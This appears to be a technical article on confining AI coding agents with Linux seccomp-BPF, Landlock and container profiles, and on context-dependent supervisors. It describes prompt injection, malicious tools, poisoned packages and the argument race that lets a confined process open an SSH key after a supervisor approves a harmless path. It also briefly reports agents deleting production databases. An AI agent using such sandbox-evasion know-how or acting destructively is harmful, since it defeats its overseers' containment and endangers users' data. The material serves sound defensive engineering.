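# Operating-system sandboxing for AI agents: fixed seccomp profiles and context-dependent policies

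## What an AI agent asks of the operating system

Operating-system sandboxing of AI agents uses the operating system to limit what an agent's programs can do to a computer. An AI agent here is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands. It can install packages, run tests, edit files and download data, often without a person reading each command first. The sandbox controls which files the agent's programs can open, which network addresses they can reach and which operating-system services they can use.

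On Linux, such limits can be fixed or context-dependent. A fixed policy is a set of rules written before the agent starts that stays the same while it runs. It is typically a profile, which lists the requests a program may make to the operating system. Linux enforces the profile with a small filter program, using a mechanism called seccomp-BPF. Under a context-dependent policy, whether a request is allowed can depend on the task, the current command or earlier events, and the rules themselves can change during the run. Researchers disagree about which kind suits agents, and much of the disagreement stems from how Linux starts programs and how little a single request reveals about its purpose.

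### Processes and system calls

The kernel is the program at the centre of an operating system, and it controls the hardware. Every other program runs as one or more processes. A process is a running program with its own memory and an identifying number, and it has no direct access to the disk or the network. To do nearly anything outside its own memory, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, such as to open a file (`openat`) or connect to a network address (`connect`). The kernel either carries out the request or returns an error. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* lists more than 300 calls, some specific to one type of processor.

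Linux splits starting a program into two calls. With `fork`, a process (the parent) makes a near-exact copy of itself (the child). According to the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, the child has its own memory and process ID, and starts with copies of the parent's handles to open files and connections. The child then usually calls `execve`, which replaces its program with a different one. This does not create a new process, and the process ID and most other attributes stay the same. The Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* therefore calls the common phrase "executing a new process" highly misleading. Since children can have children, the processes on a machine form a tree, and one shell command can produce a branch of many processes. A seccomp-BPF filter on a process also applies to every descendant that it starts afterwards.

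### The agent and its harness

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software that runs the loop is called the harness. It sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, and the model replies with text. If the reply contains a tool call, which specifies one action such as running a shell command, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

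The model usually runs on a provider's server, so the agent's system calls on the user's machine come only from the harness and its descendant processes. A system call does not record which user request led to it or what reason the model gave for the command. Unlike a fixed policy, which must work without this information, a context-dependent policy must get it from the harness.

A harness can also start sub-agents, further agents that each do part of the task. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, each sub-agent has its own context window (the text the model works from), its own instructions, a chosen set of tools and separate permissions. The sub-agent works independently and returns only the result, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains. None of this corresponds to anything in the kernel, which has processes but no agents. A sub-agent may run in the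 harness's own process or in a new one, and that choice affects which limits apply.

### One task, traced

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in a JavaScript project. The agent installs a missing package, runs the tests, edits a source file and runs the tests again.

For the install, the model requests the command `npm install`. The harness creates a child process with `clone`, a more general call that the standard C library now uses in place of `fork`, and the child calls `execve` to become a shell. The shell starts `npm`, the package installer, in the same way. As each program starts, it loads shared libraries with `openat` and `mmap`, which maps a file into memory. The installer then uses `connect` to reach the package registry, downloads the package and writes it into the project's `node_modules` directory. If the package has an install script, the installer runs it in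 another child process.

The test run begins with another `clone` and `execve`. The test runner opens source files and libraries, starts helper processes and writes some temporary files. The edit is the simplest step. A process opens one file and either writes to it or writes a new copy and moves it into place with `renameat2`.

| Step | Main system calls | Network needed | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
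| Install the package | `clone`, `execve`, `openat`, `mmap`, `connect`, `write`, `mkdirat`, `renameat2` | Yes, to the package registry | `node_modules` |
| Run the tests | `clone`, `execve`, `openat`, `mmap`, `write` | Often none outside the machine | Temporary files |
| Edit the source file | `openat`, `write`, sometimes `renameat2` | None | One project file |

A package install needs the network, but the tests that follow often don't. In *Sandlock*, a paper on a Linux sandbox for agent code, Wang and Zheng (2026) use these two steps to argue against relying on static rules alone. They think the test step should lose the install's network access and its permission to write under `node_modules`. The `execve` that starts the test runner clearly marks when this change should happen, but a single static set of rules for the whole run cannot express it. Even if the rules could change, blocking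 `connect` entirely during the test step would be too crude, because many test suites start a small server and connect to it on the same machine.

The harness determines which process edits a file. Some agents edit files through shell commands. Claude Code also has built-in tools for reading and editing files, which run outside the sandbox that confines its shell commands. A separate permission system controls these tools. Sandboxing the shell therefore does not necessarily confine everything an agent does.

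An agent makes far more requests of the operating system than a person could review. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that rules on an agent's system calls before the kernel executes them. On repair tasks taken from real GitHub issues, the system made an average of 28,167 decisions per task, covering requests about files, program execution, the network and process management. Most such requests are harmless reads of the project or installed software.

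### Why agents are hard to confine

A program is easiest to sandbox when its author can list in advance what it needs, as with a viewer for one file format. Agents differ from such programs in three ways.

AI agents start other programs and other agents. If an agent's main tool is a shell, its profile has to cover whatever the shell may run. Wang and Zheng describe a single task that runs installers, test suites, downloads and newly generated Python snippets dozens of times a minute on a developer's machine, which also stores the developer's SSH keys (files that grant access to other computers).

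Agents' programs also load large libraries. Programmers rarely make system calls directly; they call library functions that make them, so the calls a profile has to permit depend on code that neither the agent nor its user chose. For example, the C library's `fork` function has invoked `clone` since version 2.3.3, according to the Linux man-pages, so a profile that permitted `fork` but refused `clone` would stop ordinary programs from starting child processes. A numerical or machine-learning library brings in much more code than the C library does.

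An agent's legitimate actions also change with the task. Joos and Pradel give the example of a write to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a shell. An agent asked to add a directory to the user's search path needs that write, but one asked to update a README file does not, and in that case the write could plant malicious code. Large libraries and child programs make a profile longer, but careful measurement can deal with much of that problem. The dependence on the task seems to be the deeper problem, because no measurement of past runs can show whether the next task will need the write.

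### What can go wrong

An agent can cause harm without an attacker when its model misreads the situation and issues a mistaken command, such as one that deletes the wrong directory. Joos and Pradel cite reports of agents that deleted production databases or tried to wipe users' entire systems.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an issue description, a web page or a tool's output, so that the model follows them. Pirch and colleagues think that making models resist this is infeasible for the foreseeable future. They propose treating the model the way an operating system treats a user who may fall for a phishing email, with protections that must hold whatever the user does.

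Malicious tools do what their descriptions promise, but they also do something else. In one of Joos and Pradel's test cases, a tool for checking patches checked the patch and also deleted the system's file of group passwords. The conversation between model and harness showed only a normal check. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills, which are installable extensions for agents.

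An agent can run malicious code in the course of ordinary work. The `npm install` in the traced task may fetch a package that an attacker has altered, and a repository may contain tests that do damage when the agent runs them. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on macOS, mentions a variant specific to language models, in which the model makes up a package name and installs malware as a result.

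Malicious tools and poisoned packages are the best argument for guarding system calls. A guard that reads only the conversation misses them because the command looks ordinary, but the resulting deletion or theft of data still has to go through the kernel. Asking users for approval does not reliably stop these attacks either. Claude Code at first requested approval for each write, shell command and network access, and users approved roughly 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's figures in InfoQ (2026). Users may not have been careless, since most commands are harmless, but Anthropic took the rate as a sign that continuous review had lost much of its value. The company then added an operating-system sandbox and reports an 84% reduction in prompts. Most users of coding agents still run no such sandbox, according to *SideKernel*, though the evidence for that is anecdotal.

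### Two purposes of a sandbox

People use "sandbox" for two different kinds of protection, and arguments about seccomp often go wrong because each side means a different one.

One purpose of sandboxing is to protect the kernel from a program. Every system call runs kernel code, and a program that exploits a bug in that code can escape its limits altogether. Most programs never use many of the calls available to them. Blocking those calls reduces the amount of kernel code an attacker can reach and has little effect on the program.

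The other purpose is to protect files, credentials and the network from a program. A malicious package can steal an SSH key without exploiting a kernel bug. It reads the key and sends it away using `openat` and `connect` as intended, and the install step in the traced task also needs both calls.

Seccomp-BPF protects the kernel much better than it protects files and credentials. Its filter receives the system call number and the raw argument values. When a program opens a file, it passes a pointer to the file name in memory, and the filter cannot follow pointers. The filter therefore cannot distinguish opening a source file from opening a private key. It also cannot distinguish a connection to the package registry from one to an attacker's server, because the network address is behind a pointer too. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that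 "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." It describes the filter as a tool for sandbox developers and leaves policy on behaviour and information flow to other mechanisms.

The Linux mechanism Landlock lets an unprivileged program restrict its own access to files and network ports. Claude Code on Linux instead uses a tool named bubblewrap to confine its shell commands to certain directories, and a proxy outside the sandbox to control which internet domains they can reach. Its seccomp filter is optional, and Anthropic uses it only to block Unix domain sockets, which connect processes on the same machine. The file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without file limits, it could tamper with system resources to regain network access.

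Even a guard that can read the network address may be unable to tell whether a connection is safe. Joos and Pradel point out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both appear as a connection to some address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is safer because, as Anthropic observes, credentials that never enter it cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker.

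### The competing views and how to compare them

There are four competing views on how to set the limits. Advocates of fixed kernel rules want every limit in place before the agent starts, so that nothing the agent reads or runs can loosen it. Joos and Pradel want each action judged as it happens, based on the task and the current command. A third camp would write a narrow set of rules for each task, a position summed up in the subtitle of Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian's 2025 workshop paper, *A Policy for Every Purpose*. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine, cites that paper. Wang and Zheng would combine the approaches. The kernel would handle whatever can be decided in advance, and a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox that can allow or refuse a paused call, would decide the rest.

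The attack success rate is the share of test attacks whose harmful effect occurs, and the task success rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Joos and Pradel measure the first by checking whether the file changed or the data reached the attacker's server, and the second by checking whether the agent's repair passes tests that it never had access to. With no defence, 99.41% of their 340 attacks succeeded, and the agent solved 71.47% of its tasks when nobody attacked it.

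Neither number means much alone, because a sandbox that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. One defence in the same comparison came close to doing this. It used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, to approve or refuse every tool call, and it held the attack success rate to 11.47%, but the agent completed only 1.18% of its tasks. Small differences in task success deserve little weight. The test without attacks has 85 tasks, so one task changes the success rate by more than a percentage point, and the undefended agent's rate varied between 71% and 76% across test conditions.

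The attack success rate also depends on what the testers count as an attack. Joos and Pradel assume the kernel is trustworthy, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from the scope of their design. A low rate in Joos and Pradel's tests is therefore evidence that a policy protects files, credentials and the network, but not that it protects the kernel.

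## The case for fixed kernel rules

A Linux program can set fixed limits on itself without administrator rights, using seccomp-BPF for system calls and Landlock for files and network ports. Once the rules are in place, the kernel enforces them without input from a person or language model.

### From strict mode to programmable filters

Andrea Arcangeli devised seccomp in 2005 so that computers in public computing grids could safely run strangers' number-crunching programs. It originally had one mode, now called strict mode. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, a program in strict mode can make only four system calls: `read`, `write`, `_exit` and `sigreturn`, which ends the handling of a signal. Any other call ends the program. The program can process data from files and connections that are already open, but it cannot open another file or start a child process. An agent's shell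 could not run a single command under these limits, and few ordinary programs could work under them. In 2009 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, doubted that anyone used seccomp.

Linux 3.5 (2012) added filter mode, in which a program supplies its own rules, written in BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter), a small instruction set first designed for selecting network packets. The kernel rejects a filter that is invalid or longer than 4,096 instructions. Jumps only go forward, so every filter finishes. Developers usually write a profile and let the libseccomp library generate the filter, rather than writing BPF instructions by hand.

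### What a filter receives and returns

Each time the process makes a system call, the kernel runs the filter on a small read-only record. The record contains:

- the system call's number
- a code for the processor architecture, because the same number can mean different calls under different conventions
- the instruction pointer, which is the memory address of the instruction that made the call
- six argument values of 64 bits each, exactly as the program supplied them

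A seccomp filter cannot store anything between system calls, so it returns the same result for the same input values, whatever the agent has read or done in the meantime.

The filter ends by returning one of eight verdicts, here in order of precedence:

| Verdict | Effect |
|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS` | Ends the process |
| `KILL_THREAD` | Ends only the thread that made the call |
| `TRAP` | Sends the thread a signal and skips the call |
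| `ERRNO` | Returns an error code and skips the call |
| `USER_NOTIF` | Pauses the call and hands it to a supervisor |
| `TRACE` | Hands the call to a tracing program, such as a debugger |
| `LOG` | Logs the call and executes it |
| `ALLOW` | Executes the call |

`ERRNO` is usually the practical way to refuse an agent's system call. The command fails with an ordinary message such as "Operation not permitted", which the harness can pass to the model. If the process is killed instead, the model may learn only that it crashed.

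When a process has several filters, the kernel runs all of them on each call, starting with the newest, and applies the highest-ranking verdict. If one filter returns `ALLOW` and another returns `ERRNO`, the call fails. Linux has no operation for removing a filter, so a process can tighten its limits while it runs but cannot loosen them, even after an attacker has taken control of it. A refusal also outranks a referral to a supervisor, so the supervisor never receives a call that another filter has refused.

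Before an unprivileged process can install a filter, it must set the `no_new_privs` attribute. From then on, `execve` cannot give the process or its descendants more privileges. Without this requirement, a user could install a hostile filter and then start a program that runs as the superuser. When the program tried to give up its superuser rights, the filter could make the call return success without running it. As a side effect, `sudo` stops working inside the sandbox, which most people who confine an agent would probably welcome.

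### A filter for sockets

A socket is the kernel object through which a program communicates with other programs, on the same machine or over a network. A program creates one with the `socket` call, whose first argument is a number for the address family: 1 for local (Unix domain) sockets, 2 for IPv4 and 10 for IPv6. A filter can check this argument because it is a plain number. The filter below, adapted from a sample in the Linux man-pages, permits local sockets and refuses internet sockets on a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor.

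```
0  load the architecture code
1  if it is not x86-64, go to 9
2  load the call number
3  if it is above 0x3fffffff, go to 9
4  if it is not 41 (socket), go to 8
5  load the lower half of the first argument
6  if it is 1 (local), go to 8
7  return ERRNO, "Operation not permitted"
8  return ALLOW
9  return KILL_PROCESS
```

Lines 0 and 1 deal with 32-bit calls, which the same processor also accepts. In the 32-bit convention, number 41 means `dup`, which copies a file handle, so a filter without this check would apply its rule to the wrong call. Lines 2 and 3 exclude x32, a rarely used convention with the same architecture code but an added high bit in the call number. Line 4 lets through everything except `socket`. Line 5 loads only the lower half of the argument because a filter reads four bytes at a time and the kernel ignores the upper half of this argument.

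If the `npm install` from the traced task tries to create an IPv4 socket, the comparison on line 6 fails, line 7 returns the error, and the install stops. If a program tries to create a local socket, the comparison succeeds, the filter jumps to line 8, and the kernel creates the socket.

Line 6 permits one family instead of refusing families 2 and 10. The man-pages strongly recommend such allow-lists. A deny-list needs updating whenever the kernel gains a dangerous call or option, and the addition gets through until someone updates the list.

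The filter is still somewhat crude. The test suite in the traced task may start a server on the same machine, usually with an IPv4 socket, and the filter refuses that too. It cannot make an exception for the machine's own address because the address only appears in later calls. Connections opened before the process installed the filter keep working. A complete profile would also have to refuse `io_uring`, an interface that takes batches of operations without a separate system call for each.

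### Why a filter cannot tell two files apart

File paths, like network addresses, are behind pointers that a filter cannot follow. Suppose a program calls `openat` with a path stored at address 0x7ffd1a40. The filter receives only that number, and the program can store `src/app.js` there now and the path to the user's SSH key a moment later. `openat` also takes flags as a plain number, so a filter could refuse every call that opens a file for writing, but that rule would apply to the whole disk. In the newer call `openat2`, the flags are behind a pointer too.

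Seccomp filters can read the values of a system call's arguments, but they cannot follow pointers to data in memory, such as a file path. If they could, another thread in the same process could change the path after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it, because threads share memory. The Linux kernel documentation presents this restriction as a strength because it prevents such races.

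Even a safely read path would not reliably identify a file, because paths can be relative to a directory and can pass through symbolic links, which redirect to another location. A reliable rule about files has to apply after the kernel has worked out which file the path refers to.

### Landlock: fixed rules for paths and ports

Landlock applies its rules at that later point. It is a Linux Security Module, a kernel component that can refuse an operation at set points in the kernel's code. In *seccomp*, Brindus changed Docker's default profile to let containers use Landlock, because Landlock can restrict access by file path and seccomp cannot.

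The official Landlock documentation (Salaün, 2026) describes how a process can restrict itself in three steps. The process first creates a ruleset that names the kinds of access to control, such as reading files, writing files or connecting to TCP ports. The ruleset refuses all of these unless a rule allows them. The process then adds rules, each of which allows certain kinds of access beneath one directory or on one port. Finally, it applies the ruleset to itself. As with seccomp, an unprivileged process must set `no_new_privs` first, and it can add restrictions later but never remove them.

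For the JavaScript task, a harness could allow reading and executing programs under `/usr`, reading and writing in the project and a temporary directory, and connecting to the ports for DNS and HTTPS. `npm` would need a few more entries, such as its cache. The test runner could then open every source file, but an `openat` on the SSH key would fail, no matter how the program wrote the path. Seccomp cannot provide this protection, which is arguably the most valuable one for an agent on a developer's own machine.

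A process can apply up to 16 Landlock rulesets, and an access succeeds only if every ruleset allows it. Within one ruleset, a single matching rule is enough to allow access. A rule that allows reading the home directory therefore also covers the SSH keys inside it, and no other rule in the same ruleset can exclude them. Whoever writes the policy has to list only the directories the agent needs. Landlock also stops a process from getting around the rules by moving a file into a directory where the process would have more access to it.

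Landlock has several gaps. Its network rules cover port numbers but not addresses or domain names, so a rule that allows port 443 for the package registry also allows it for an attacker's server. Landlock does not yet restrict `stat`, which reads a file's size and dates, or `chmod` and `chown`, which change its permissions and owner. A confined process could still check whether an SSH key exists or change the permissions on the user's other files. It can also keep using files that were already open when it applied the ruleset.

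Landlock's coverage also depends on the kernel's age. Version 4 of Landlock introduced rules for TCP ports, and version 10 introduced rules for UDP. Version 12 adds rules for namespaces, which give a group of processes its own view of part of the system, and for capabilities, the separate privileges into which Linux divides the superuser's power. The version 12 rules are so new that they appear in the October 2026 documentation but not in Salaün's June 2026 edition, for Linux 7.2, which stops at version 10. Salaün advises developers to detect the version and enforce whatever the kernel supports. That is sensible for most software, but it means that the same agent sandbox can be weaker on an older machine without any visible failure. Landlock may also be turned off, since an administrator has to enable it at boot if the distribution has not.

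### The default profiles of Docker and Kubernetes

An agent that runs in a container usually gets a seccomp profile not designed for agents. A container is a group of processes that runs on the host machine's kernel with its own view of the file system and network. Docker is the best-known software for running containers on one machine, and Kubernetes manages them across many machines.

Docker's default profile is an allow-list that returns a permission error for every other call. Docker's documentation puts the number of refused calls at around 44 out of more than 300. That figure is old: Docker was already using it in February 2016. The documentation now also has a table of 55 calls that the profile refuses entirely or for certain arguments, and describes the table as incomplete. Most of the entries fall into a few groups:

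| Group | Examples | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the host | `init_module`, `kexec_load`, `reboot` | They can change, replace or restart the kernel that all containers use |
| System clock | `clock_settime`, `settimeofday` | Containers share the host's date and time |
| Mounts and namespaces | `mount`, `setns`, `unshare` | They can rearrange the isolation around a container |
| Key storage | `add_key`, `keyctl` | Containers share the kernel's keyring |
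| Tracing and inspection | `perf_event_open`, `process_vm_readv` | They can reveal information about the host or other processes |
| Batched operations | `io_uring_setup`, `io_uring_enter` | Past vulnerabilities allowed escapes from containers |
| Obsolete calls | `uselib`, `ustat` | Modern programs have no use for them |

Well over half of the calls in Docker's table also require a capability that containers normally lack, so for these calls the profile is a second barrier.

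The profile is broad because one list has to work for databases, web servers and compilers. Docker describes it as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". It allows all the system calls in the traced JavaScript task, as well as those a malicious package would use to read an SSH key and send it elsewhere. According to the Go package reference pkg.go.dev, the profile can adapt its rules to the kernel version, the processor architecture and the container's capabilities, none of which relates to the task.

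Docker's profile blocks the creation of new namespaces, which does matter for agent sandboxes. Bubblewrap, the tool that confines Claude Code's shell commands on Linux, builds its sandbox out of new namespaces, so it normally fails inside a default container. Seccomp filters and Landlock rulesets still work there and add to the container's existing limits.

Kubernetes has no default profile. A Pod (a group of one or more containers) can request `RuntimeDefault`, the profile supplied by the machine's container software. Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* warns that these profiles can differ between containerd and CRI-O, two common choices, and between their releases. The containerd source code that Google publishes for its container operating system has another allow-list, in which a comment beside the call `cachestat` notes that it arrived in Linux 6.5. Someone has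 to add each new call to the list by hand before containers can use it.

A Kubernetes Pod with no seccomp profile specified runs without a filter unless an administrator has turned on a setting on the machine where it runs. The setting has been stable since Kubernetes 1.27 but was still off by default in 1.36, which is no longer the latest release. A team that moves its agent from Docker to Kubernetes can therefore lose the seccomp profile without an error message.

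Much narrower profiles are possible when the program is simple. The Kubernetes tutorial includes one that permits just 54 system calls, for a small web server that returns a fixed line of text. That removes most of the kernel's interface from an attacker's reach. But the permitted calls include `openat`, `connect` and `execve`, so even this profile does little to protect files and credentials.

### How a fixed profile changes under pressure

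On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a process in a default Docker container gain extra privileges and affect other containers on the same machine. The flaw affected kernels dating back to around 2017, and a working exploit was public before many Linux distributions had a patch. Programs could reach the faulty code by creating an `AF_ALG` socket, which gives access to the kernel's encryption functions.

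Docker (2026) describes two attempts to block `AF_ALG` sockets. Version 29.4.2, released on 1 May, changed the default profile to refuse `AF_ALG` in the first argument of `socket`, much as line 6 of the filter above does. An older call, `socketcall`, combines several socket operations and passes the address family through a pointer. Docker's filter could not check the family there, so the new profile refused `socketcall` altogether. This cut off networking for many 32-bit programs, including the game-server tool SteamCMD.

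Five days later, version 29.4.3 permitted `socketcall` again and moved the refusal to AppArmor and SELinux, security modules that act when the kernel creates the socket. Docker kept the filter on `socket` as an extra layer. On a host running neither module, `socketcall` remained open, and only a kernel patch would close the gap. Docker's table of refused calls still lists `socketcall`, contrary to the release notes, so anyone who relies on the profile should check the notes or the profile itself.

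The episode supports fixed rules because an update to one program protected every container on a host when many users had no kernel patch to install. It also supports writing the rules narrowly. The ten-line socket filter permits only one address family and no 32-bit calls, so it would have blocked `AF_ALG` from the start. Docker could not be that strict because some of its users depend on 32-bit programs, but a profile for an agent that only works on modern JavaScript projects probably could be.

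Docker has kept tightening the profile since. Version 29.10.0, released on 16 November 2026, blocks a set of obsolete socket families. The current version, 29.10.1, followed on 24 November.

### The cost of each check

A filter adds little work to a system call. The socket filter runs six instructions for most calls and eight for `socket`, and it never waits for another program. The work grows with the length and number of filters, because the kernel runs every filter on a call even after one has returned a kill verdict. According to the Linux man-pages, a thread's filters can total at most 32,768 instructions.

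Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per repair task. At eight filter instructions per decision, that is about 225,000 instructions, which a processor executing a billion instructions per second would finish in less than a quarter of a millisecond. The actual time is longer because entering the filter also takes time and a task involves many calls that AgentBouncer does not check. Even a thousand times this estimate would add only about a quarter of a second to a task that typically lasts minutes.

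Long allow-lists take longer to check, because a call near the end of the list may need hundreds of comparisons. Since version 5.11, Linux has avoided most of this work with a cache of filter verdicts. When a process installs a filter, the kernel records which calls the filter allows regardless of their arguments, and later lets those calls through without running the filter. If a process has several filters, all of them must allow the call unconditionally. With the socket filter, every permitted call except `socket` is cached this way, including the `read`, `write` and `openat` calls that make up most of an agent's activity. The filter still runs on calls whose arguments it inspects, so a profile that checks many arguments is slower as well as harder to write.

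### The argument from determinism

Fixed rules are attractive for agents mainly because text cannot change them. A prompt injection may change what an agent tries to do, but a seccomp filter checks system call numbers and argument values, and Landlock checks access to files and ports. Neither takes input that an attacker could use to argue for an exception.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, likewise argue that a defence gives attackers something new to attack if it uses machine learning to detect attacks or a language model to work out what a task needs. They cite studies in which attackers defeated both kinds of defence. They also tested SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, and found that a guest could still get a smart-home agent to open the front door.

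SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which neither users nor programs can override the rules. It controls tool calls and messages between agents, but not system calls. Each agent, tool and database has fixed security labels. SEAgent keeps a graph of how information moves between them and checks each path against a written policy to decide whether to block an action, allow it or prompt the user. On two collections of test attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 0%. On separate sets of legitimate tasks, the task success rate matched that of an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, a defence that has a language model plan the tools for each task, reduced task success by up to 34%.

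These results are good evidence that written rules can stop prompt injection without much loss of useful work, but weaker evidence for seccomp profiles. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy, which excludes the malicious patch checker and the poisoned packages that are the best reasons to guard system calls. SEAgent's rules are also only partly fixed. Its labels and policies stay the same, but its decisions depend on where the information came from, including earlier rounds of the conversation, and a seccomp filter has no record of this.

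Ji and colleagues' definition of privilege escalation also creates a difficulty for fixed rules. They define *T_q* as the smallest set of actions that fulfils a user's request *q*, and count any action the agent takes outside *T_q* as privilege escalation. But *T_q* differs from one request to the next, and they acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance. A fixed policy has to allow the actions needed for every expected request, so it will usually allow too much for any single one. Supporters of fixed rules can accept this if the extra actions do little harm.

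Salaün warns that a separate program that polices kernel resources can suffer from races, and that its information about the system's state may differ from the kernel's. Landlock avoids both problems because it makes its decisions inside the kernel, where the operation is carried out.

Fixed rules are also easy to audit. A reviewer can read a Docker profile before the agent starts, and anyone who tests the same call against it will get the same result. The kernel can log refusals, and an administrator with the right privileges can extract the filters from a running process to check that they match the profile. If a language model approves actions instead, reviewers can only test it on examples.

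A predictable rule can still be wrong. A profile that lets a malicious package read the SSH key will do so every time. The guarantee that a filter cannot be removed also applies only after the filter is installed, and the software that installs it can fail. In June 2026, Docker fixed a flaw that let a crafted build request turn off both seccomp and AppArmor for the build container without the user's permission.

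## The case for judging each action as it happens

A seccomp filter receives one system call at a time, with no information about the reason for it. A supervisor program outside the sandbox can also use context such as the user's request, the current command and everything that happened earlier in the run. When the filter returns `USER_NOTIF`, the Linux kernel pauses the call until the supervisor answers. The supervisor can allow a call for one task and refuse the same call for another.

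In Joos and Pradel's `~/.bashrc` example, one agent task needs to write to the file and another does not. The program would open the file with the same flags in both cases, so a single rule for all tasks would be wrong for one of them.

Pausing the call also prevents harm, whereas a monitor that watches events and kills the offending process may act only after a file has been deleted. However, it is hard to ensure that the kernel executes the same call the supervisor approved, a problem researchers have known about for more than twenty years.

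### How user notification works

A process that wants a supervisor asks for a listener when it installs its filter. The listener is a file handle on which the kernel announces paused calls, and the process passes it to the supervisor. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes what happens next. Suppose the test runner in the JavaScript task opens `src/app.js`:

1. The filter pauses the call. The test runner calls `openat`, the filter returns `USER_NOTIF`, and the kernel puts the calling thread to sleep without executing the call.
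2. The supervisor reads the request. It receives the thread's ID, a number unique to this request, and the same record that the filter received.
3. The supervisor inspects the arguments. The record holds only the memory address of the path. Unlike the filter, the supervisor can open the program's memory through the `/proc` file system and read the path at that address.
4. The supervisor checks that the request is still live. A signal may have interrupted the call, after which the program may have reused the memory for something else. The thread may even have ended, and Linux may have given its ID to an unrelated thread. The supervisor therefore asks the kernel whether the request number is still valid, and it has to do this after each read and before it uses what it read.
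5. The supervisor replies. It can refuse the call with an error code, perform the operation itself and return the result, or tell the kernel to continue with the original call.

The manual's sample program uses all three replies for `mkdir`, which creates a directory. If the path starts with `/tmp/`, the supervisor creates the directory itself. If the path starts with `./`, it lets the kernel carry out the call. For any other path, it returns an error, which the calling program receives as an ordinary failure.

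Since Linux 5.9, a supervisor has also been able to open a file and add the resulting handle to the program's open files, so the program continues as if its `openat` had worked normally. If the supervisor crashes, calls that the filter refers to it fail with "Function not implemented", so the agent stops working but doesn't escape the sandbox.

### The argument race

A refusal is safe because the kernel never executes the call. "Continue" is riskier. The supervisor checked its own copy of the path, but the kernel goes back to the program's memory and reads the path again when it executes the call. Only the calling thread is asleep in the meantime. Any other thread in the same process can still write to that memory:

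| Moment | Thread A | Thread B | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `openat` with the path `src/app.js` and falls asleep | Runs | Waits |
| 2 | Sleeps | Runs | Reads the path and approves it |
| 3 | Sleeps | Replaces the path with that of the SSH key | Prepares its reply |
| 4 | Sleeps | Runs | Replies "continue" |
| 5 | Wakes up, and the kernel opens the SSH key | Runs | Has a record of an approved read of `src/app.js` |

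Checking that the request is still live does not reveal that the contents of the thread's memory have changed, because the thread is still waiting for an answer to the same call.

According to the manual, user notification "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call". Developers intended the feature for a privileged supervisor that does things the program cannot do for itself. The manual's example is a container manager that mounts a disk for a container. If the container requests a mount that it has the right to make itself, the manager can reply "continue", because the kernel will apply its usual checks to whatever arguments are present when it runs the call. In general, this reply is safe only when the kernel or another security mechanism would stop the call if its arguments became dangerous.

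The race described in the warning affects only arguments that a program passes by pointer, such as paths, network addresses and the command line in `execve`, so it does not rule out context-dependent policies. Plain numbers are passed in processor registers, which the kernel copies as soon as the call begins, so a supervisor can safely decide on the address family of a `socket` call. The race also needs code written to exploit it. An agent that deletes the wrong directory by mistake will not be rewriting its own arguments during the call, so a supervisor that replies "continue" still protects against honest errors, but it does not reliably protect against a poisoned package, which could contain such code.

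### Systrace and the older debate

The idea of having an outside program allow or deny system calls goes back at least to Janus, a 1996 sandbox. Its designers first relied on Linux's debugging interface, which turned out to be a poor basis for security, and later wrote their own kernel module.

*Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) described a similar tool, Systrace. The operating system OpenBSD had included it since 2002, and NetBSD also adopted it. The kernel immediately handled system calls that were always allowed or always refused. For the rest, it paused the process while a separate program checked an ordered list of rules for that call. One rule let a name server accept requests only on port 53. A rule could permit the call, deny it, or open a window where the user decided, much like the approval prompts in today's coding agents. Systrace could also generate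 a policy by recording what a program did in a training run.

Provos knew about the argument race. His remedy was for Systrace to replace the program's arguments with the copies it had checked, kept in kernel memory that the program could read but not change.

In the same year, Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* catalogued the mistakes that the Janus team had made or narrowly avoided. These included the argument race and a problem with threads that share a working directory. If one thread changes the directory after a check, the relative path `shadow` may refer to a harmless file during the check and to the system's password file a moment later, even though the path itself is the same. Janus did not support multi-threaded programs, and Garfinkel knew of no similar tool run from outside the kernel that had solved the problem. This limitation was tolerable in 2003, when relatively few Linux programs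 used threads, but it would rule out much of what an agent runs today, including `npm`, whose JavaScript runtime is multi-threaded.

Watson's 2007 paper, *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, showed that the danger was practical. Watson attacked three systems that intercepted system calls, including Systrace, and the races succeeded every time. In one test, a tool built on Systrace logged the wrong command. In another, a confined program got past its network limits. Another of the three systems came with 23 ready-made policies for Unix, 16 of which were vulnerable. The policies that were not vulnerable included some that checked only the call number.

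Watson found that the length of the delay between check and use made no measurable difference to the effort an attack took. The delay was 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles in the system that made its decisions inside the kernel, and more than 100,000 in Systrace, which had to consult another program. A language model that deliberates for seconds is therefore not much more vulnerable to such an attack than a fast program.

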